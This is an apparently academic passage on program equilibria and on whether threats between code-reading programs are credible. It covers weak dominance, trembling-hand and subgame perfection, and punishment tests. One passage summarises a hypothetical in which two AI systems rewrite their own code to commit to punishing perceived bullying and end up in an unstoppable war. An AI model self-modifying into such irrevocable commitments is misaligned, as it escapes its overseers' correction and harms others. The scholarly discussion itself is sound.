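When T meets S, S finds that T would fight AlwaysDemand, so S shares and T yields. Both players get 2. This is an equilibrium because player 1 can't get more than 2 in this game, and player 2 would get 2 from AlwaysShare and 0 from any other program.

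AlwaysYield doesn't dominate T. S demands when it meets AlwaysYield, so AlwaysYield earns 1 against S, while T earns 2. AlwaysYield does better against AlwaysDemand, earning 1 while T earns 0. Player 1's payoff against S depends on the program it submits as well as the action that program takes, because S responds in a way that gives a higher payoff to a program that would fight.

A better candidate than AlwaysYield is a program V that fights only the exact text of AlwaysDemand and yields to everyone else. Player 1's payoffs are as follows:

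| Player 2 submits | T | AlwaysYield | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **AlwaysShare** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **AlwaysDemand** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **AlwaysDemand with a comment** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

V weakly dominates T. They earn the same against the first three programs. Against all others, T fights and gets 0, the lowest payoff in the game, while V yields and gets at least 1. A rule against weakly dominated programs therefore removes the equilibrium between T and S.

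V can't replace T, though. Player 2 could submit AlwaysDemand with a comment added. V yields to that program, so Player 2 would get 3. T's threat works only because T also fights programs that S doesn't cover.

But player 1 can satisfy the rule by adding a line to T that makes it yield to one more program, which shares only with the exact text of the amended T and demands from every other program. The amended T can build this program's text from its own. Against this program, the amended T earns 2 and every other program earns at most 1, so nothing dominates the amended T. It is still in equilibrium with S, and player 2 gains nothing by submitting the extra program, which would also earn 2. So the rule removes T but keeps a program that differs from it only in its response to an opponent that nobody expects to meet.

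The rule does remove one outcome, the wasteful corner (1, 1), where player 1 fights half the time. In an equilibrium with this outcome, player 1's program must hold player 2 to a payoff of at most 1, whatever program player 2 submits. Player 2 never earns less than player 1 in this game, so player 1's program never earns more than 1 either. AlwaysYield always earns at least 1, and against AlwaysDemand it earns 1 while any program that supports (1, 1) earns at most 1/3. AlwaysYield therefore weakly dominates every such program.

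All other equilibrium payoffs of the demand game survive. Payoffs that give player 1 more than 1, including the wasteful (1.2, 1.2), arise when both players submit the matching program, which compares the two texts. A player who changes this program triggers the punishment and earns strictly less, so the program is the only best reply to its copy and no other program can dominate it. Payoffs that give player 1 exactly 1 and player 2 more than 1 may require a program with an extra line like the one in T.

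### Allowing for mistakes

Reinhard Selten introduced trembling-hand perfection in 1975 to allow for players who occasionally make mistakes. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) gives a convenient form of the definition for finite games. In this form, each player almost always plays the equilibrium strategy but has a small probability of playing each of the other actions. The equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for *some* way of shrinking these probabilities to zero, each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the others' error-prone strategies at every step.

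With programs, a mistake means submitting an unintended program, and one can spread a small probability over all programs. T fails this test because V dominates it. V earns the same as T against some programs and more against the rest, so V has a higher expected payoff when every program has some probability.

Whether T does better than AlwaysYield depends on which mistakes are likely. Suppose player 2 intends to submit AlwaysShare, against which T and AlwaysYield both earn 2, but submits S by mistake with probability a and AlwaysDemand by mistake with probability b. T's expected payoff is then 2 − 2b and AlwaysYield's is 2 − a − b, so T is better if a is greater than b. If a is 1% and b is 3%, T's expected payoff is 1.94 and AlwaysYield's is 1.96. All other mistakes favour AlwaysYield, because T fights those programs.

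When player 2 intends to submit S, mistakes hardly matter. T earns 2 against S and AlwaysYield earns 1, so if the only possible mistake is submitting AlwaysDemand, T does better than AlwaysYield as long as player 2 makes that mistake less than half the time.

The same is true of all equilibria that van Damme calls strict, in which each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others'. Suppose the players submit the matching programs for (2, 2), and let ε be the total probability of a mistake. Player 1 gets at least 2(1 − ε) with the matching program and at most (1 − ε) + 2ε with any other program, so the matching program is better if ε is below 1/3, however the mistakes are distributed. The limit for player 2 is 2/5. Even the matching programs for (1.2, 1.2) remain best replies if the total probability of a mistake is below 1/11.

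Trembling-hand perfection therefore favours programs that match texts. It keeps the matching program, which fights everything except its own copy, but removes T, which fights slightly less. When both players submit the matching program, player 1 would lose by making its program more lenient, because player 2's copy would detect the change in the text and demand. S reacts to such a change only if it affects how player 1's program treats AlwaysDemand.

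In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the test removes no equilibria if one can choose the mistakes freely. Take any equilibrium and let P be player 1's program. Suppose that player 2's most common mistake is a program that cooperates with the exact text of P and defects against everything else. P earns at least 3 against this program, and every other program earns at most 1. If this program makes up more than two thirds of player 2's mistakes, P's gain of at least 2 against it outweighs any loss against the others, which is at most 4. P was already a best reply to the intended program, so it is now the only best reply. The same argument works for player 2. Two DefectBots therefore pass the test, as do two FairBots and all the lopsided bargains.

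In the demand game, the test removes only the (1, 1) corner, as weak dominance does.

### Choosing the mistakes

To remove more equilibria, one has to restrict which mistakes are likely. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) proposes one such restriction for ordinary games. A player may choose one action more often than another only if it has a higher expected payoff, and an equilibrium counts only if such behaviour can come arbitrarily close to it. This rules out mistakes that make a worse program more likely than a better one, but it keeps every strict equilibrium of a finite game, because all the unintended actions can be equally likely. The matching programs for (1.2, 1.2) therefore pass if programs have a maximum length, since there are then finitely many of them. An example in the same paper shows that the restriction doesn't even remove all weakly dominated strategies.

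One could instead fix the probabilities of the unintended programs in advance, for instance by making shorter programs more likely. This can decide between FairBot and PrudentBot. Suppose both players intend to submit FairBot, against which both programs earn 3. CooperateBot is shorter than ChivalryBot, so players would submit it by mistake more often. If it is more than twice as common, and the other unintended programs treat FairBot and PrudentBot alike, PrudentBot does better and the FairBot equilibrium fails. If ChivalryBots were common enough, the PrudentBot equilibrium would fail instead.

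A designer who uses such a rule has to say where the probabilities come from. Shorter programs may be easier to write, but a mistake in a long program usually produces another long program, not a short one like CooperateBot. If most unintended programs are slightly altered copies of the intended one, many will contain syntax errors or behave almost as intended, and PrudentBot's extra check will rarely matter.

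Tournaments provide a little evidence about the programs that people submit. According to Glass, the top three finishers in a 2013 tournament between arbitrary programs that could read each other's source code ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. FairBot and PrudentBot would have done equally well against these three, because neither could have proved that a random player would cooperate.

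## Can subgame perfection be applied to programs?

Weak dominance and trembling-hand perfection leave most equilibria of the demand game in place, including those in which player 1's program fights even though yielding would give player 1 a higher payoff. Selten's earlier refinement, subgame perfection, targets such threats. It applies to games in which players move in turn, and removes plans that a player would want to abandon when the time came.

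### A threat and a promise

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, explains the idea with a crisis between two rivals. Player 1 either escalates or backs down. Player 2 sees this and then has the same choice.

| | Player 2 escalates | Player 2 backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 escalates** | −5, −5 | 1, −1 |
| **Player 1 backs down** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 needs a plan with two parts, one for each thing player 1 might do. If nobody randomises, there are three Nash equilibria:

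- Player 1 escalates, and player 2 plans to do the opposite of whatever player 1 does.
- Player 1 escalates, and player 2 plans to back down in either case.
- Player 1 backs down, and player 2 plans to escalate in either case.

The last of these rests on an empty threat, like the shop's threat to fight the newcomer. If player 1 escalated, player 2 would get −5 by carrying out the threat and −1 by backing down. The equilibrium in which player 2 always backs down contains an equally doubtful promise. If player 1 backed down, player 2 could get 1 by escalating, but plans to back down and get 0.

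A subgame is the part of a game that follows a point at which the player to move knows everything that has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never reach. In a finite game where everyone sees all earlier moves, you can find these equilibria by working backward. As *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) describes it, the last player picks the better option, you copy the resulting payoffs to the move before, and so on. Here player 2 backs down after escalation and escalates otherwise, so player 1 escalates and gets 1 instead of −1. Only the first equilibrium on the list is subgame perfect.

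### Why the program game has no later move

If the players of the demand game chose actions directly and player 1 moved second, player 1 would always yield. Subgame perfection would therefore remove the (2, 2) equilibrium, in which player 1 threatens to fight.

This argument fails for programs. Neither player knows the other's program when choosing their own, so no subgame begins between the two submissions. A computer then runs the programs, but it has no payoffs and makes no choices. The only subgame is the whole game, so every program equilibrium is subgame perfect.

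*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) similarly requires simultaneous commitments only to form a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose them. The moves that the players still make themselves afterward have to satisfy sequential equilibrium, a counterpart of subgame perfection for games in which players may not know all earlier moves.

### When one player submits first

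Subgame perfection rules out some equilibria if player 1 submits a program first and player 2 reads it before choosing one, because each program that player 1 might submit then starts a subgame.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 could submit a program that cooperates with probability p if the other program is CooperateBot, and otherwise defects. Player 2 earns 3p by submitting CooperateBot and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so CooperateBot is the best reply if p is above one third. Player 1 then earns 4 − p, so the payoffs approach (3⅔, 1) as p falls towards one third. Player 1 can't earn more than 3⅔ with any program, because player 2 can always get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, and 3⅔ is the most player 1 can get when player 2 gets at least 1.

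At exactly one third, player 2 is indifferent. In the ultimatum game, player 1 proposes how to split 100 and both get nothing if player 2 refuses, so player 2 is likewise indifferent to an offer of nothing. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives two subgame perfect equilibria of that game. Player 1 claims 100 and player 2 accepts every offer, or player 1 claims 99 and player 2 accepts every offer except the one that leaves nothing. The program game has no counterpart to the claim of 99, because player 1 can always choose a probability closer to one third. If player 2 refused at exactly one third, player 1 would therefore have no best program. So in a subgame perfect equilibrium, player 2 accepts at one third, and the payoffs are exactly (3⅔, 1).

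Nash equilibrium would allow much more in this sequential game. Player 2 could plan to submit DefectBot against every program except one that always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates a third of the time. Player 1 would then submit that program and get 1, while player 2 would get 3⅔. But this plan isn't subgame perfect. If player 1's program instead required its opponent to cooperate with probability 0.34, player 2 would get 3.66 by meeting that requirement and only 1 by carrying out the plan.

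Subgame perfection reduces the region of equilibrium payoffs to the corner that is best for whoever submits first. It also rules out mutual cooperation. In the market-entry game, if the firms randomise independently, the first firm gets 5 4/9 and the second gets 1.

In the demand game, the result depends on who submits first. If player 2 does, they submit AlwaysDemand and the payoffs are (1, 3). If player 1 does, they submit a program that yields to AlwaysShare and fights everything else. Player 2 then submits AlwaysShare, and the payoffs are (2, 2). Subgame perfection does not rule out this threat to fight, because player 1 has no choice left to make when player 2 replies.

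Player 1 can safely use a program that compares texts, since player 2 can read which text it requires. This removes the need to guess the other player's exact code, but only because player 1 now sets the terms.

The first player's advantage depends on the other player learning the rule before acting. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) considers a version in which one player chooses an action while the other, without knowing that action, chooses a rule for replying to it. In the only Nash equilibrium, the first of these players defects and the second chooses a rule that always defects. A rule that copies the other player's action doesn't sustain cooperation, because if the other player is going to cooperate, a rule that always defects earns 4 instead of 3.

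It is also unclear whether real players would accept such one-sided deals. *A tutorial for computer scientists* notes that people often don't play a subgame perfect equilibrium in practice. If player 2 refused the offer with p = 0.34, player 2 would lose 0.02 and player 1 would lose 2.66. A player 2 known to refuse such offers would get better ones, but this habit would be a commitment made before player 1 commits.

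### The race to commit

If the player who submits first gets 3⅔ and the other gets 1, both will want to go first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a general problem for agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in, and gives in to credible threats itself, so it gains by committing before the others do. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

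According to *The Commitment Races problem*, the order in which the agents learn about each other is what matters, and clock time is only a metaphor for it. An agent is "later" if it knows about the other's commitment when it makes its own. In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 would therefore have been better off not reading player 1's program, if player 1 had known in advance that player 2 would not read it.

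Kokotajlo mainly worries that both sides will commit without knowing about each other's commitments. In one example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Both count any demand above a fair share as bullying, but they calculate that share differently. Years later they meet and end up in a war that neither can stop. Kokotajlo answers the objection that destructive fights are fairly rare among people by arguing that an AI system could make a drastic commitment far more easily, because it could change its own code.

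In the demand game, suppose each player can either commit immediately, without seeing the other's program, or wait. Player 1 can commit to fight anyone who doesn't share, and player 2 can commit to demand. A player who waits can read the other's commitment and reply to it. If both wait, a coin toss decides who submits first.

| | Player 2 commits | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 commits** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
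| **Player 1 waits** | 1, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |

If one player is sure to wait, the other should commit, and if one is sure to commit, the other should wait. There is also an equilibrium in which player 1 commits with probability 1/5 and player 2 with probability 1/3. Both then get 0 with probability 1/15, and the expected payoffs are 1.33 and 2.4, less than each player would get if both waited.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), is more optimistic about the outcome but describes the same danger. Each side makes a severe threat before looking at what the other has done, and then they find that their threats conflict.

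Subgame perfection can predict the outcome of a program game only once the order of submission is fixed, and that order largely determines the outcome. The standard program game has no order. One can justify this by assuming that neither player can see the other's program before submitting, but a player who could commit publicly beforehand would have a reason to do so.

### Simulated rounds

Simulation-based programs bring back an order of moves in another way, because their nested simulations correspond to the earlier rounds of a repeated game. One could require a program's rule to be subgame perfect in that game, meaning that following it is a best reply after every possible history.

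Tit for tat, the rule behind the simulating FairBot, fails the test of subgame perfection. Suppose one player defects once by mistake. Under tit for tat, the other player defects in return. That player gains 1 in the current round by retaliating but loses 3 in the next, because the opponent will copy the defection. With probability ε there is no next round, so forgiving the mistake is better if 3(1 − ε) > 1, or ε < 2/3. Tit for tat makes cooperation strictly better than defection for the same values of ε, so whenever the threat to retaliate is strong enough to deter defection, the player would prefer not to carry it out.

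A rule that defects forever after any defection passes the test when ε is at most 2/3, because nobody gains by cooperating with a player who will always defect. A milder rule cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round, and otherwise defects. After one defection, both players defect for one round and then cooperate again. This rule passes when ε is at most 1/2.

To see what this implies for programs, suppose that ε is 0.01 and both programs use a shared list of random numbers, but player 2's program has a bug that makes it defect in round 2. The expected payoffs are then:

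| Rule in both programs | Subgame perfect? | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect forever after any defection | yes | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Tit for tat | no | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Defect for one round after a defection | yes | 2.95 | 2.99 |

The rule that deals worst with the bug passes the test, and tit for tat, which deals with it better, fails.

It is doubtful whether subgame perfection should apply to programs at all. In a repeated game, a player who has to punish someone lowers their own payoff by doing so and could decide not to. A simulated round has no payoffs, and the player made their only decision when they submitted the program. Filan pointed out in the interview with Oesterheld that a program such as CliqueBot doesn't calculate expected payoffs, because its reply is written into the code.

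Oesterheld claims that his programs inherit properties of the strategies they are built from and elicit the same responses from opponents as those strategies do in the repeated game. This supports using the repeated game to work out an opponent's incentives, but it doesn't make a nested simulation a decision.

The test would make more sense for a program that chooses by calculating expected payoffs when it runs. As Cooper and colleagues note, a simulated program can't tell how many rounds come after it. A calculating program would therefore have to consider how its action affects later runs, much as a player in a repeated game considers later rounds.

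Even if one accepts the test, it removes few outcomes. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) points out that the folk theorem for repeated games still holds under subgame perfection if the players observe each other's moves. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger condition, that the same strategies remain optimal for all high enough discount factors, which for programs would mean for every small enough ε. It still proves a folk theorem for observed moves, with an adjusted minimax payoff.

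Even the threat to fight in the demand game can be subgame perfect in the repeated version. Suppose that after player 2 demands, player 1 fights for one round, and both then return to Yield and Share. If player 1 fails to fight, player 2 demands in every later round and player 1 yields. Fighting lowers player 1's payoff by 1 in the current round but raises it from 1 to 2 in every later round, so it is worthwhile if ε is at most 1/2. Demanding raises player 2's payoff by 1 in the current round but lowers it by 2 in the next, so it isn't worthwhile if ε is at most 1/2. Player 1 therefore has a reason to carry out the threat, unlike in the one-shot game.

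### Commitments that leave something open

Subgame perfection applies more naturally if the programs leave some decisions to the players. Kalai and colleagues (2007) suggest studying devices that only restrict what their owner can do, so that the owner still has to choose later. They think a full theory of commitment should be dynamic, with commitments that grow gradually and that others can only partly observe.

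A program could carry out the agreement if the texts match, and otherwise tell its owner what the other program will do and let the owner choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the owner would defect, since defecting is always better. The threat to defect is therefore credible, so mutual cooperation and the lopsided bargains remain equilibria. In the demand game, player 1 would yield to a program that demands. Player 2 can predict this and will demand, so the (2, 2) equilibrium disappears. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players need to commit only to cooperating, while in the demand game player 1 must also commit to punishing.

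But if player 1 can choose between this program and one that fights automatically, the automatic one is more useful as a threat. Subgame perfection rules out the threat only if no available program would carry it out.

Partial observation complicates matters further. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Katz and Shapiro that delegating a decision can't really change the equilibrium if the other player doesn't observe the delegation. But Fershtman and Kalai showed in 1997 that such delegation can change payoffs drastically if one considers only perfect equilibria.

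### Empty threats between bounded players

Cryptographers face a related problem when they design protocols in which self-interested parties exchange messages in turn, each using a computer program with limited running time. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, argue that the natural versions of subgame perfection are too strong for this setting.

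In one example, player 1 picks a secret number x and sends f(x), where f is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Player 2 wins by guessing x. With unlimited time, player 2 could always find x, but a program with limited time will almost always fail. Both players choosing at random is therefore a Nash equilibrium, up to a negligible gain from deviating.

Subgame perfection would require player 2's program to be a best reply after every message. But for any particular message, there is a short, fast program that contains the right answer. No single program can do as well as each of these on its own message, so none meets this requirement. Similarly, DupocBot defects against a cooperator if it can't find a proof of cooperation within its limit, and a program with the answer written into it would do better against that opponent.

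Gradwohl and colleagues show that requiring a program to do well only after most messages is too weak. They change the game so that each player gets 2 if both send 0, and each gets −2 if exactly one does. Otherwise they play as before. Choosing at random among the other messages passes the weaker test, because player 2's reply to 0 never comes up. But player 2's plan to answer 0 with something else is an empty threat. If player 1 sent 0, player 2 would want to send 0 too, so player 1 would do better by sending it.

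Their solution is threat-free Nash equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which no player faces an empty threat at any point. A player faces an empty threat if a different move would earn them more, provided that the other player then replied sensibly instead of as planned. Replying sensibly means that the rest of the play contains no empty threats either, so one has to work backward from the end.

Threat-free equilibrium is more permissive than subgame perfection. In Slantchev's crisis, it rules out the equilibrium in which player 1 backs down, because player 1 would gain by escalating if player 2 replied sensibly. But it keeps the one in which player 2 always backs down. Player 2's promise is not credible, because player 2 would escalate if player 1 backed down. But player 1 would then get −1 instead of 1, so player 1 has no reason to test the promise. Gradwohl and colleagues note that, in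 games without limits on computation, every threat-free equilibrium leads to the same outcome as some subgame perfect equilibrium.

Gradwohl and colleagues assume that each player chooses a program before the game and can't change it later, as in a program game. But their programs only exchange messages and don't read each other's code. A player who doesn't know the other's program may well assume that it will reply sensibly, whereas in a program game the player can read the code and see whether it will fight. They also leave the general case of simultaneous moves open, so their definition doesn't cover the standard program game. If player 1 submits first in the demand game, the threat to fight isn't empty, because player 1 has no later move at which to reconsider, unless the program hands the decision back to player 1.

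Halpern and colleagues instead keep the requirement that players reply well in every situation, but allow a small margin of error. They study repeated games played by programs with memory and limited running time. In their computational subgame-perfect equilibrium, after every history and whatever the programs' memories contain, no player can gain more than the margin by switching to another program with limited running time. This condition has to hold once the game is large enough. It covers all possible memory contents because a deviating program could have overwritten its own memory before the current round.

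Their construction shows how punishment can meet this condition even when it hurts the punishers. The players punish a deviator for a fixed number of rounds, rather than forever, and then return to the agreed play. With three or more players, the punishers coordinate in secret by sending encrypted messages through their moves. A program that happened to contain the secret key could exploit this, so the punishers never use the same key for long.

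Their definition carries over more easily to simulation-based programs than to programs that compare texts, because simulation-based programs, like the players in their model, respond only to each other's moves. In the demand game, let ε, the probability that a round is the last, be 0.001. Suppose player 1 fights for ten rounds after player 2 demands, and nobody punishes player 1 for yielding instead. Fighting then lowers player 1's expected payoff by about 0.01, so the threat satisfies the definition if the margin is 0.01. With a margin of 0.005, player 1 could fight for only five rounds, which would still be enough to deter player 2.

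## Can threats that cost the threatener be ruled out?

Subgame perfection does not rule out the threat to fight in the standard program game, because player 1 has no later move at which to reconsider. One could instead rule out self-defeating threats, which are threats that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out than if dropped. The threat to fight is self-defeating because, if player 2 demands, player 1 gets 0 by fighting and 1 by yielding.

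Hardly any published work applies a rule of this kind to program games. Duclaux and colleagues, for example, put no condition on how a program treats deviators. The closest ideas come from papers about other games. The versions for programs given here are new, as are the calculated results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the demand game.

### Best replies everywhere

The simplest rule, called the output test here, is that a program's action must always be a best reply to the other program's action.

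If two programs pass this test, their actions are best replies to each other and therefore a Nash equilibrium of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is never a best reply, so CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot all fail and only mutual defection remains. In the demand game, only (1, 3) remains. The test removes the threat to fight, but it also removes every outcome that programs added to the base game.

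The output test also assumes that the opponent's action is fixed, even though it depends on the player's own program. When two FairBots meet, each earns 3, and under this assumption either could earn 4 by defecting. But a player who submitted a program that defected would earn 1, because the other FairBot would defect too.

### Best replies only as punishments

A weaker rule, which we call the punishment test, restricts a program's action only when the other player submits something other than the equilibrium program. The action must then be a best reply to what the deviating program does.

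The results are the same as for programs that hand the decision back to their owner after a deviation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat to defect is credible, so mutual cooperation and the unequal deal with payoffs (3.6, 1.2) both survive. The market-entry game is similar because entering is always a best reply.

In the demand game, player 1's program has to yield to AlwaysDemand, so player 2 can always get 3. Only (1, 3) gives player 2 that much, which rules out both the equal split (2, 2) and the wasteful (1.2, 1.2).

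Under the punishment test, any player can submit a program that always plays an action of their choice and count on a best reply, so each player must get at least what they could get by moving first in the base game. Sometimes they can't all get that much. *Testing threats in repeated games* (Spiegler 2005) uses a version of Chicken in which both drivers get 4 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. A driver whose program never swerves would get 5, because the other's program would have to swerve in reply. Both drivers would therefore need at least 5, but their payoffs never add up to more than 8, so no program equilibrium of this game passes the punishment test or the stricter output test.

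When pirates divide 30 gold pieces, the game has an equilibrium that passes the test, but the even split fails it. If pirate 1 always defects, pirate 2 earns 14 by also defecting and at most 9 otherwise. Pirate 2's program must therefore defect, and pirate 1 keeps 14. By the same reasoning, pirate 2 is guaranteed 14, so pirate 3 gets nothing. Hiring lawyers would have prevented this, but it costs each punisher 5.

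Three lines of work on neighbouring problems give similar results for the two main examples. The first concerns repeated games. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) describes a version of the folk theorem in which a subgame perfect equilibrium can give players any feasible payoffs that improve on a Nash equilibrium of the base game. The players credibly threaten to return to that Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (3.6, 1.2) improves on (1, 1) for both players. In the demand game, no payoffs improve on (1, 3) for both players, because 3 is the most player 2 can get.

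*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops the usual assumption that when one player changes their mind, the other player's action stays the same. A translucent player may believe that the other player would notice the change and react to it. The paper also assumes that players expect each other to remain rational after such a change. Under these assumptions, the possible strategies are those that remain after players repeatedly discard minimax-dominated ones. A strategy is minimax dominated if even its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some other strategy.

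Fighting earns at most 0 and yielding earns at least 1, so player 1 discards Fight. Against a player who always yields, Share earns 2 and Demand earns 3, so player 2 discards Share. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can earn 3 while defecting can earn as little as 1, so neither action is discarded. No action is discarded in Chicken either, so this approach avoids the punishment test's difficulty with that game.

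### Cooperation without binding programs

Salcedo (2013), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, asks what players can achieve in a single round if they can't commit to anything. In his example, two prisoners hire a lawyer, who schedules their meetings with the prosecutor in random order. The lawyer advises each prisoner to stay silent unless the other has already confessed. The prisoners learn nothing else.

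With the payoffs used here, a prisoner who is advised to stay silent earns 3 by doing so. Confessing instead earns 1 if the other prisoner hasn't met the lawyer yet, because the lawyer will tell the other to confess too, and 4 if the other has already stayed silent. The two cases are equally likely, so confessing earns 2.5 on average, which is less than staying silent earns. The punishment is credible because confessing is a best reply.

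The lawyer can't enforce the lopsided deal, however. Suppose player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates with probability x. In the cases where both are to cooperate, player 1 has to choose first at least a third of the time, or player 1 would gain by defecting. But then player 2 sometimes chooses after player 1 has cooperated, when it's too late to punish player 2. Player 2 earns 3x by cooperating and at least 1 + x by defecting, so x must be at least one half. Player 1 can therefore get at most 3.5 from such a deal, which leaves player 2 with 1.5. With programs, by contrast, each player can punish the other in every case.

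Salcedo first defines his equilibrium as if players would carry out any punishment, and then asks which punishments are credible. In the demand game, the first definition allows (2, 2), with player 2 choosing first and the mediator telling player 1 to fight if player 2 demands. The credibility requirement rules out (2, 2) because player 1 always does better by yielding and would ignore the advice.

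### A comparison with the situation before the threat

*Subgame Credible Nash Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a different rule for games with several stages, based on whether punishing leaves the punisher worse off than before. The rule keeps subgame perfection and adds a condition on equivalent subgames, which are points from which the same game follows. If a player's plan differs between two of them, the change must not lower that player's own payoff from then on.

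Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma and then a second game. In the second game, both get 3 if they both choose Left, 1 if they both choose Right, and nothing otherwise. They agree to cooperate and then choose Left, but to choose Right if anyone defects. A defector gains 1 in the first game and loses 2 in the second, so neither player defects. The agreement is subgame perfect, because Right is a best reply to Right. But the second game is the same whatever happened in the first, and a player who carries out the threat ends up with 1 instead of 3, so the new condition rejects the agreement.

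It also rejects the usual ways to sustain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who punishes a defection by defecting forever earns 1 per round instead of 3. Even a player who punishes for only one round earns 2 less in that round. *Subgame Credible Nash Equilibrium* states that when each stage has only one Nash equilibrium, only one equilibrium of the whole game passes. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

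A program game has no second stage. The closest counterpart is to compare how a program acts against the equilibrium program with how it acts against a deviating one, since the base game is the same in both cases. The condition then says that if a program treats a deviator differently from how it treats the equilibrium program, its owner must earn at least as much against the deviator as in equilibrium.

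This removes cooperation that rests on the threat of mutual defection. CliqueBot earns 3 against its copy and 1 against DefectBot, so it fails. FairBot and PrudentBot fail for the same reason, and a more sophisticated program would too. In any outcome other than mutual defection, at least one player earns more than 1. That player's program can't react to DefectBot, because no program earns more than 1 against it. The other player could then defect without punishment, so in equilibrium they must already always defect. But nobody earns more than 1 against a constant defector, which is a contradiction. In the demand game, a similar argument leaves only (1, 3).

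In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the condition seems to attribute to the punisher a loss that the deviator causes. When DefectBot replaces CliqueBot's copy, CliqueBot's owner loses 3 because the opponent defects, and regains 1 by defecting in return. The comparison makes more sense in a repeated game, because the defection is in the past and the players could go back to cooperating. In a program game, the punisher's payoff still includes the harm that the deviator does.

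One could instead compare the punishment with sticking to the agreed action against the same deviator. Defecting against DefectBot then passes because it earns 1 instead of 0, while fighting against AlwaysDemand still fails because it earns 0 instead of 1. This version gives the same results as the punishment test in these two games. It also applies to Chicken, where a program that never swerves passes because it never changes its action.

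| Rule | Payoffs that survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Payoffs that survive in the demand game |
|---|---|---|
| Every action is a best reply | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Every punishment is a best reply | all equilibrium payoffs | (1, 3) |
| Punishing earns no less than the equilibrium | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Punishing earns no less than the agreed action against the same deviator | all equilibrium payoffs | (1, 3) |

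All four rules remove the equal split in the demand game. They differ only over whether cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Threats that someone has seen

Under subgame perfection, player 2 believes a threat because player 1 *would* want to carry it out. Spiegler instead requires that this belief rest on evidence from the play itself. In his Nash equilibrium with tests, a concept for infinitely repeated games, a player who gives up an immediate gain because of a threat must have taken that gain the first time the situation came up and seen the response.

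In his example, both players of repeated Chicken swerve in every round from round 4 on. In round 1, player 2 drives on while player 1 swerves. In round 2, they swap, which punishes player 2 and lets player 1 see how player 2 responds. In round 3, player 2 drives on again. By round 4, each has seen what happens when one of them drives on.

This concept is not a refinement of Nash equilibrium, because tests are costly and a player who already believed the threat would do better to skip them. Spiegler suggests that it fits players who must justify their behaviour to an audience, such as a delegate who answers to a constituency. It can also rule out patterns of play that subgame perfection allows. If the base game has a single Nash equilibrium that is better for both players than any other outcome, they must play it in every round.

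It doesn't rule out the threat to fight, though. Suppose that player 1 yields but fights for one round after any demand, while player 2 demands until player 1 fights and then always shares. The repeated demand game would go like this:

1. Player 2 demands and player 1 yields, for payoffs of (1, 3).
2. Player 2 demands again and player 1 fights, for payoffs of (0, 0).
3. From then on, player 2 shares and player 1 yields, for payoffs of (2, 2) in every round.

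Player 2 has seen that demanding leads to a fight. Player 1 has seen that yielding leads to another demand, and so has a reason to fight once. (Spiegler assumes that players are never indifferent between two replies, as player 2 is during a fight. Paying player 2 slightly more for demanding in a fight fixes this and changes nothing else.)

A one-shot program game has no earlier rounds in which to test a threat, but a program can test it in a simulation without losing any payoff. The program S from the discussion of weak dominance does this when it runs player 1's program on AlwaysDemand. PrudentBot's check of how its opponent treats DefectBot serves the same purpose in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A rule requiring players to verify the threats they rely on would keep S and PrudentBot but reject a pair of FairBots, which never check how the other treats defectors.

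Such a rule guards imperfectly against bluffs, without limiting how much a real threat may harm the threatener. For example, the program V, which fights only programs whose text exactly matches AlwaysDemand, would pass S's test although it yields to every other program that demands.

### How harsh should a threat be?

Player 1 doesn't have to threaten to fight with certainty. If player 1's program fights a demand with probability 1/3, player 2 expects 2/3 × 3 = 2 from demanding, no more than from sharing. Carrying out this threat lowers player 1's payoff by only 1/3 on average, instead of 1. The threat is still self-defeating, so it fails all four rules, but a player who can't exclude a mistake would prefer it to a certain threat.

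Uncertainty about payoffs has the opposite effect. *The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games* (Conitzer, 2024) studies games in which we know only how each player ranks the outcomes. Players may let a mediator choose their action, and the mediator punishes anyone who doesn't. An equilibrium is robust if it remains an equilibrium for all payoffs that fit the rankings. Conitzer mentions a conjecture that mediators and program games can achieve the same outcomes, which would extend his results to programs.

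Suppose a successful demand is worth x to player 2, while sharing is still worth 2. The program has to fight with probability at least 1 − 2/x, which is 1/3 if x is 3 and 2/3 if x is 6. If x could be any number above 2, the program has to fight with probability 1.

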